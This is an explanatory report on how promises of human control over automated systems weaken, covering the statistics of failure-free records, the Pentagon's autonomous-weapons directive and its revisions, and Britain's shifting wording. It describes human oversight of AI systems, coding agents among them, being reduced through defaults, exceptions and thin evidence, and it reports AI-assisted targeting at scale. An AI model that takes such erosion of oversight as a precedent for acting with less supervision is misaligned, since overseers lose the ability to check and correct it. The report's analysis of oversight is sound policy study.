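# How promises of human control over automated systems weaken as the systems are deployed

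## What a promise of human control is, and how it can weaken

Human control of an automated system means that a person approves, supervises or can override what the system does. Governments and companies that introduce such systems often make a human-control commitment, which is a public or written promise to keep a person in that role. They have made these commitments for armed drones, airliners, self-driving test cars and AI coding agents (programs that write and run software on a user's behalf). They have also made them for driver assistance, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must supervise and remains responsible. Many of these commitments have weakened as the systems spread.

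California's rules for self-driving cars are an example. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, noted that in 2016 the state required a trained driver behind the wheel of any such car on a public road. California has since let companies carry passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Whether the state broke a promise or sensibly retired one depends on what the companies and regulators knew about the cars before they ran without drivers, and on how they knew it.

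### Where the person stands

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can guide or override the system once it is running. Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, calls such systems "off-the-loop".

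The terms apply to actions more than to machines. A drone may fly itself and still wait for an order before it fires. A coding agent may read files freely but need approval to delete one. So a promise to keep a human in the loop means little unless it specifies which actions it covers.

A place in the loop does not guarantee control either. Wood points out that an operator may have to press a button to release a weapon without understanding the situation or the machine well enough for the press to count as a judgment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons accordingly requires that trained operators be able to understand the system readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security.

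Her best example shows that less human control can be safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of the climb, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" while they closely monitor the launch. (In the terms above, that puts them on the loop.)

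Wood goes further and argues that people can control even an off-the-loop weapon by fixing beforehand where, when and against what it may operate. He compares it to a thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the early morning. The owner still controls the temperature for the rest of the day, and is still responsible if a sick visitor catches a chill. The argument seems right if the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith, as Wood assumes. If control lies in limits set in advance, then a larger search area or a longer mission reduces it even when nobody's role in the loop has changed, so checking a promise of control includes checking those limits.

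### The forms a promise takes and the ways it loosens

A commitment to human control can be written into a law, as California's was, or an internal directive, as the Pentagon's was. It can also be a design rule, such as that a car stop steering itself when the driver's hands leave the wheel, or a staffing rule, such as that every cockpit have two pilots. A product's default settings can amount to a commitment too. Many coding agents, for example, came with a permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. Some commitments are only public statements by a minister or a chief executive.

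These forms differ mainly in who can undo them and how visibly. A legislature has to vote publicly to amend a statute. A company can change a default overnight with a software update, and a minister's successor can stop repeating the pledge.

The most visible way to loosen a commitment is to rewrite it, though it can still be hard to tell what the change means. In 2013 Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. The UN expert group on such weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the new phrase expresses the same idea, and that diplomats probably adopted it because some states found the old one too political. Wood may be right, but "context-appropriate" also gives each state more room to decide how much control a context calls for.

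An institution can also weaken a promise by keeping its text but changing what a key word covers, such as "appropriate", "supervise" or "test". Readers sometimes take such words to promise more than they do. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the Pentagon's directive as mandating human involvement in every operational use of AI systems, but the phrase Wood quotes from it is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official could considerably reduce human control in practice without changing that wording.

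A promise can also weaken through exceptions. A rule that a person must approve every action can be changed to exempt harmless ones, and the list of actions counted as harmless then grows. A safeguard can also remain available but be turned off by default, so that users have to switch it on. Or fewer people may keep watch, as when one supervisor per vehicle becomes one for several.

In the last case, the person keeps the same title and the same button but stops checking. Nothing changes on paper, so this is probably the hardest kind of weakening for an outsider to detect.

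### Erosion, justified relaxation and a test to tell them apart

Some loosening is reasonable, so this report uses two terms. *Erosion* is a loss of human control, in wording or in practice, without evidence that the system is safe enough to justify it. *Justified relaxation* is a loosening based on adequate evidence gathered beforehand. The carrier-launch rule would count as justified relaxation, provided the Navy had compared launches by computer and by hand before it wrote the manual.

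"Beforehand" matters because a company that removes its supervisors on a hunch has eroded its commitment even if no accident follows. It did not know at the time that the step was safe. "Adequate" is harder to define. The proof required rises with the possible harm, so a tool that might misplace a comma needs less than a car that might kill someone. Reasonable people will disagree about cases in between.

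Five questions bring most of the relevant facts into view, whether the system is a drone or a coding agent:

1. What did the government or company promise?
2. What changed, in the wording or in the practice?
3. What evidence of safety existed before the change?
4. Who produced that evidence?
5. Did anyone reverse the change after harm?

The question about who produced the evidence matters because a developer that gains from wider autonomy has a reason to choose flattering measures, and outsiders often lack the data to check them. Developers' evidence can still be good. The question about reversal is mainly about how the institution treats its promise once there is a visible reason to keep it. It is less about whether the original change was justified, since a single accident is weak evidence about an accident rate.

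### How attention and standards wear away

Human control loosens through at least three processes, which happen in different places and probably need different remedies. People tend to describe them all by saying that everyone "got used to it".

*Habituation* is the fading of a person's response to a repeated signal. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless permission prompts may approve the next one without reading it. Researchers have recorded habituation in laboratories and in ordinary computer use.

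*Automation complacency* is poorer monitoring of a system by people who have found it reliable, and it can occur without any signal. For example, a safety operator is employed to watch a self-driving vehicle under test and take over if it errs. After months of faultless driving by the vehicle, the operator has learned that watching the road makes no difference, and watches it less. People therefore monitor a system less well as it becomes more reliable. Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, describe a similar drift among soldiers, who question an AI system less as it proves fast and consistent, while the pace of operations leaves them less time to think. They call the effect measurable but offer no measurements.

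Kahn worries mainly about automation bias, which is closely related to complacency. An operator with this bias tends to over-rely on the machine, siding with it even after seeing contrary evidence that a complacent operator would miss.

Cutting the number of prompts should slow habituation, but it may also increase complacency, because the agent does more work that nobody looks at.

*Normalization of deviance* is an organisation's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety rules because nothing bad has yet followed. It can happen even when every individual stays alert. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal between segments of a booster rocket.

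Vaughan had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and NASA seemed to fit, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission had found that managers, under schedule pressure, flew Challenger with known flaws and overrode engineers who objected the night before the launch. Vaughan changed her mind after studying the archives. She reports in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that NASA's managers had followed every one of the agency's launch-decision rules. The engineers who objected that night had themselves repeatedly recommended flying, even though seals had come back damaged from earlier launches.

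In Vaughan's account, the engineers originally expected no damage to the O-rings. When they first found some, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would back up the first, and judged the risk acceptable. She considers this the critical decision because it set a precedent. From then on, the engineers compared new damage with what they had already accepted rather than with their original expectation of none.

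Later warnings were easy to explain away. Several flights without damage would follow a damaged one. In January 1985 a shuttle came back with the worst damage so far after three nights on the pad at around 20°F, but the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to recur in Florida, and nobody hurried to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year erosion was appearing on every flight, which reassured the engineers because they had predicted it. When they finally advised against launching Challenger below 53°F, they had no test results on cold and erosion to persuade the managers, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

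The "deviance" in Vaughan's phrase was a departure from what the design was supposed to do. The people involved followed procedure, and she describes their behaviour as conformity. An organisation can hold every review and collect every signature while changing what it counts as acceptable risk at each meeting.

Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, after foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found the same pattern. The design permitted no foam strikes, but the first ones did no serious harm, and NASA came to classify them as "in-family", meaning within past experience. After an especially large strike in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier ones and put off the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. The Board also found that NASA had made many of the changes the Challenger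 commission recommended but that management had undone them over time, which suggests that a reversal after harm may not last.

The theory calls for some caution. Columbia Magazine reports that the Board invited Vaughan to join it, so its use of her concept isn't independent confirmation. Both cases also ended in disaster, whereas organisations presumably accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless and are rarely written about. NASA did ground the shuttle, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and other defects that looked plainly dangerous. Vaughan's work explains well how an organisation can persuade itself to accept a risk, but it is less useful for predicting which tolerated anomaly will kill someone.

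### How little an uneventful record proves

Habituation, complacency and normalization all grow during a run of days when nothing goes wrong. People naturally take such a run as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, and we can use simple statistics to calculate how much.

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with n trials without a failure. When p is small, this upper bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

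If a developer has let a coding agent run unsupervised for 500 sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is one failure in about 167 sessions. A company that ran 1,000 sessions a day at that rate would average six failures a day. Even an agent that fails once in every 500 sessions, on average, has a 37% chance of getting through 500 without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell that from 500 sessions.

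Showing that an automated system rarely causes serious harm can take an impractical amount of testing. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death along the way would mean more miles. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

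Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on their death rate is roughly 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. This record is consistent with a car much safer than a human driver or one far more dangerous.

These calculations overstate the evidence for the system's reliability because they assume that every trial is alike. A software update can change the failure rate, which makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Five hundred sessions on one familiar project provide little evidence of how the system will perform on the next. Supervised trials also don't directly show how a system would perform without its supervisor. Test cars almost always carried a trained operator who was ready to take over, so a clean record reflected both the car and the operator, and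 developers had to work out afterwards what the car would have done alone.

Proving a system safe before loosening human control may be impossible when the measure of safety is deaths on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that no one can accurately gauge the cars' safety until a great many are on the roads. Early release might also help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, though a public backlash against early crashes could stop the industry. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show whether the cars are safe enough. They call for new testing methods and for regulation that adapts as knowledge improves, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

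A partial solution is to count events that happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one are enough to say something useful about either rate. Near misses should be even more common, but they help only if people treat them as signs of danger, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed.

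The second set of studies tested how near misses affect people's later choices. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but they felt safer at the same odds. This suggests that showing people accurate statistics may not be enough to correct the effect.

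The participants were making decisions about imagined projects, with much less at stake than in a launch. But they included NASA staff, which makes it harder to attribute the result to inexperience. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found the same pattern across different hazards and levels of expertise. In their account, people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. When a safety operator grabs the wheel in time, the company can record that near miss either as a mile without a crash or as a crash the car would have had without the operator.

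## Armed drones and the Pentagon's rule on human judgment

In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator drone, and by October of that year armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan. A Predator could not pick a target or fire on its own, so every shot needed a human in the loop. A crew in a ground station, sometimes thousands of miles away, watched the drone's video feed and fired its missiles by remote control.

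American officers later described this arrangement as a rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for counter-drone weapons, said Pentagon policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". That April General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that he thought this was consistent with current policy.

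The Pentagon did not require a "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons, as Gregory Allen explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's written policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and does not contain the phrase. The directive has always allowed for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

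Officials still promise the public more human control than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

### What the directive requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive on November 21, 2012. It was meant for a department that expected to use more autonomy. That summer the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to use autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out.

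The current version of the rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement, also in the earlier version, is that designers build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording can be interpreted broadly. It applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can comply by making judgment possible, although other clauses cover training and care in use. Judgment over "the use of force" also need not mean judgment about each target. By Wood's reasoning, a commander who sets the weapon's limits beforehand has already exercised that judgment. "Appropriate" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

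Some other clauses are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

Missile defences that fire automatically are a good argument for flexible wording. Allen points out that dozens of militaries already use them, with broad acceptance. An officer on a ship under attack from many missiles at once may not have time to approve each interception. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would have to ban such defences or make exceptions for them.

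### From "a human operator" to "an operator"

Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense reported, and stressed that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. But the editors removed the word "human" from the key definitions.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon attacks | "without further intervention by a human operator" | "without further intervention by an operator" |
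| A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets | "selected by a human operator" | "selected by an operator" |
| Software may help with targeting if | "human control is retained" over target selection | "operator control is retained" over target selection |
| A weapon that people can stop is | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" |
| Senior officer in the review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice Chairman |

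The change has little effect by itself, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" and the central requirement still includes "human judgment".

The edit makes a good deal depend on the glossary's definition of "operator". A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. If a later version allowed software to be an "operator", a drone attacking targets chosen by a computer program would no longer count as an autonomous weapon. Anyone comparing the next version with this one should probably check that definition first.

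The semi-autonomous category is still wide. Software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and choose when to fire, so long as an operator controls which targets to attack. The operator must select individual targets or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the operator selects only a model of tank and the weapon searches for examples, the weapon is autonomous.

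An operator who accepts a computer's suggestions one after another keeps formal control but may not exercise any judgment, given the automation bias that worries Kahn. NOTUS reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people must have been working in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but it does suggest how much material they had to get through.

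Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that a reportedly outdated record labelled a military facility, and anyone who approved the strike did not catch the error. NOTUS does not attribute the mistake to AI.

The other revisions of 2023 mostly concerned procedure. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was intended to make such weapons easier to advance. That may be right, but the aim need not be sinister, since clearer procedure could also correct officers who wrongly believe that a weapon is illegal and so do not exercise judgment about it.

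### How the senior review works

A military service that wants a weapon with autonomous functions first has to decide whether the weapon needs senior review. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at materiel (equipment such as missiles and drones);
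- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against materiel.

Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive altogether. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice.

The first approval comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must verify seven points, including that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the service has plans for realistic testing. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

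The second review comes before the military puts the weapon into use. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research among the three reviewing officials, who verify another seven points. Plans are no longer enough, and the service must have demonstrated that its training, controls and doctrine allow operators to exercise judgment. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

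These requirements are serious, and they include evidence before deployment, which is needed to justify relaxing human control. On paper, the senior review is one of the better procedures a government could adopt for deciding when a machine may act without a person's approval.

Updates are a harder problem because machine-learning systems need frequent retraining. Allen warned in 2022 that a full review for every update could become an insurmountable barrier. He suggested that officials approve the process for making updates and specify which new features would require another review. Under the 2023 text, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Smaller changes still require testing, but they could add up to a weapon that the reviewers never considered, and someone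 would have to notice that.

Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set a time limit for a waiver, or require the department to announce one. The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing, so a weapon that skips the senior officials' review should still go through trials.

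The public knows almost nothing about how often any of this happens. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review, and he took this as proof of the review's rigour. That seems weak evidence, since some officers thought policy forbade such weapons and others could avoid the review by designing weapons so that an operator still selected the targets. Allen notes that the directive expressly exempted the counter-drone uses that Pelini, who worked in that field, believed it banned.

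DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Defense Department spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders can therefore study the procedure in detail without learning which weapons have passed or failed it, or whether a deputy secretary has ever signed a waiver.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

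On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, whereas the first version of the directive had lasted just over ten years.

Trump's stated reason for the memorandum is that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept developing their own. Agencies are to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test their systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable.

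Still, the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only in a criticism of competitors who neglect it. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which at most puts a human on the loop. This wording may not mean much, because the memorandum covers office software as well as weapons, and the updated directive could keep the old phrase, though nothing in the order requires the department to do so.

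The timetable is more worrying because the new rule on when weapons may be autonomous was due a month before the testing methods that could help show whether those weapons were safe. Officials had 90 days to update the directive and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI.

The deadline for the directive was September 3. In late September the government had still not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Tan Jingjing's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which drew on the Washington Post. None had become public by early December, so there is no new wording to compare. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some new rules may exist in secret. Tan also describes American diplomats in Geneva pressing to delete a requirement that people review AI-selected targets, which hints at the administration's preferences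 but not at the directive's text.

The Pentagon may have changed another document first. Bloomberg reported in June that it had revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how forces choose what to strike, and expected AI to play a larger part. Two Russian outlets relayed the findings, Life.ru in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) and Sputnik in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). According to Sputnik, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under present rules but allows for a future shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. A Joint Staff spokesperson replied that the revision came from years of comprehensive study.

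Both outlets have Russian state backing and a motive to make American plans look reckless, so the exact wording deserves caution. If the account is accurate, the doctrine anticipates wider autonomy but does not yet authorise it.

### Testing time and the cost of caution

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and civilians if the new directive sped up deployment, compressed testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment. He was particularly concerned about friendly fire. He also argued that an adversary might trick a hastily deployed weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. A weapon that performs well in routine trials can still fail when an adversary is trying to make it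 fail.

Funding for testing may matter as much as the directive's wording. The Pentagon's office for operational testing sets standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the ones it oversees have met them. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The department could keep every testing requirement in the directive and still do much less testing.

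Other analysts worry more that the rule lags behind the technology. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They want the directive's definition to restore the word "human" and cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator, including such software.

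Taken alone, this would tighten the rule, because the directive would cover targeting software that acted without a person, even if each drone it commanded looked like a simple munition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan reaches the more modest conclusion that updating the definitions would be enough.

Bondar and Mande also want the military to move faster. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. Without that link, a drone that needs a person's approval is useless. Uncrewed weapons can also keep soldiers out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the mission to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia learns from each use of its own autonomous weapons.

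The comparison with Russia is weaker than they make it sound. They say in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Perhaps they mean different degrees of autonomy, but the case for hurrying depends on how far ahead Russia is.

Their actual proposal is fairly careful: the military would experiment in its own exercises, evaluate how the systems behave and fail, and expand autonomy progressively. That could produce the evidence needed to justify relaxing human control, if commanders waited for the results. Gallego could presumably accept much of this proposal. The two sides differ mainly on whether to judge a weapon ready by a deadline or by test results.

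Horowitz, who served in the Biden administration, is less alarmed than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability and that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. Soldiers have strong reasons not to want unreliable weapons beside them, but those reasons protect civilians in the target area less well. Horowitz still thinks Congress should write the human role into law.

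### The attempt to put human judgment into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on June 10. The relevant provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that the provisions also draw on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

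The draft takes "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive and adds more concrete requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop an attack, and would have to record how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which could be valuable because people readily treat near misses as successes. A separate clause would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

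The Senate text is stronger than the directive in one respect. It would require every covered system to allow supervision, so a human could at least be on the loop, while the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon. It is unclear how a human could supervise a drone that has lost its link to its operator, which is when the military most wants autonomy.

The bill does not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI technologies. NOTUS notes that the text does not specify what human judgment over a military attack would look like. The draft also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which is weaker than it may sound, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody was able to stop.

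The main benefit would be durability, since a defence secretary can reissue a directive but cannot change a statute. The committee would also write the existing review process into law, along with criteria for testing.

By early December, Congress had not enacted the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, includes a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The committee's June draft is not a reliable guide to what a compromise will contain. Until a law with such a provision takes effect, the Pentagon can change its human-judgment requirement on its own.

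### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive was overdue, the Pentagon began creating a large organisation to use the weapons the directive governs. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, described its purpose as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services.

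*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, under a memo dated November 30, the department planned to choose a commander by January 7, 2027 and begin initial operations by October 1. Creating a new combatant command requires authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate his existing authorities if legislation did not arrive.

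The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and it doesn't mention human judgment. The omission may not matter much, because the directive binds combatant commanders anyway. They need approval from senior officials to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

The incentives are more of a concern. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 to speed up the use of such weapons, began with a budget of $225 million. Bondar and Mande report that the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. The same year's request would shrink the testing office. If Congress approved both, far more weapons would go to review, with far fewer testers to support it.

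### The five questions applied

Pentagon officials' assurance that a person is always in the loop has been inaccurate since at least 2012, when the department adopted a written procedure for approving weapons without one. The directive itself, however, has barely loosened. The 2023 edition kept the human-judgment requirement and a demanding review.

It is less certain that the Pentagon follows its rules in practice. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report on military AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so some of these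 departures may affect weapons that the directive covers.

The June memorandum bases its case on bureaucracy and foreign competition and cites no test results. The department may have good results that it keeps secret, and the Joint Staff's years of study may have been thorough. But nearly all such evidence would come from the services that want the weapons and from officials of the same department. The testing office is more detached than the services, which is one reason its budget matters. If the new directive widens autonomy based only on the memorandum's arguments, that will be erosion, whereas a change that follows successful trials of particular weapons could be justified relaxation. Outsiders would need to see at least a summary of the trials to tell which it was.

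There is no public case of the Pentagon tightening the directive after an autonomous weapon caused harm. The department does not disclose which weapons have passed the senior review, so the public would have trouble recognising such a case.

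## Britain's pledge of human control and the drone war in Ukraine

Britain used to promise more human control than the Pentagon did. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence wrote that the operation of British weapons would "always be under human control". In late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with current policy, which was mostly true because the ministry had rewritten its promise in 2022.

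### The British wording since 2011

The UK Ministry of Defence promised human control in two doctrine publications on unmanned aircraft and then in a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Charles Clover's Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes that paper, as well as a later British submission to the United Nations and remarks by Carns. The newest document, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), is also from the ministry and covers four years of spending.

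| Date | Statement | Words on human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Doctrine | No current intention to develop systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain" |
| 2017 | Doctrine | Weapons will "always be under human control" |
| 2022 | Policy paper | "there must be context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets |
| 2024 | UN submission | "no intention of developing" weapons that lack such involvement |
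| May 2026 | Carns | "there must be a human in the loop", but also an ability to remove the human |
| June 2026 | Investment plan | None in the foreword or the executive summary |

The 2011 wording described what the ministry intended at the time, and in the same passage the ministry said it was looking to automate further where this made systems more effective. The wording also required only that a person be somewhere in the chain of command, and that person did not have to be the one approving a particular shot.

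The 2017 doctrine was firmer and called human control an "absolute guarantee" of oversight. But the ministry defined an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do. A drone that searched for tanks and attacked the first one it found would have counted as only automated. So Britain gave up very little when it promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments.

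Some campaigners doubted that the promise of human control would last. The Register (2018) covered a report on Taranis, an experimental British drone that could plot its own route while searching for targets. The report warned that the rule allowing only humans to authorise fire "could change".

In 2022 Britain replaced "control" with "involvement". The policy paper explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The new wording allowed Britain to use a weapon that nobody supervises, as long as someone has decided where, when and against what it may operate. Wood's thermostat argument is a fair defence of this position, but the position falls far short of an absolute guarantee.

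In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the new phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, since the phrase does rule out releasing a weapon with no limits at all. But as with the UN group's similar phrase, the ministry decides what each context calls for. The 2024 submission has the same weakness, because it defines fully autonomous weapons as those "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. Britain's promise not to build such weapons therefore lets Britain decide how much human involvement is appropriate.

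Carns's remarks did not formally permit anything new. If he meant that an operator could set a weapon's limits and then lose contact with it, the 2022 policy already allowed that. He said Britain has missiles that "can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He didn't name one, but the Royal Air Force's Brimstone, which can search a preset area for vehicles by radar, fits the description. The Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, which would go further than the policy. In February, the government had begun reviewing its rules for uncrewed systems.

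The investment plan of June 30 did not change the rules either, but it pays for weapons that could make use of them. The ministry will spend more than £5 billion on autonomous systems over four years. Under Project NYX, up to 24 autonomous armed drones will fly alongside the Army's Apache helicopters by 2030, and their tasks will include precision strikes, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*. The plan also funds autonomous fighter jets and the small first-person-view drones that both sides fly in Ukraine.

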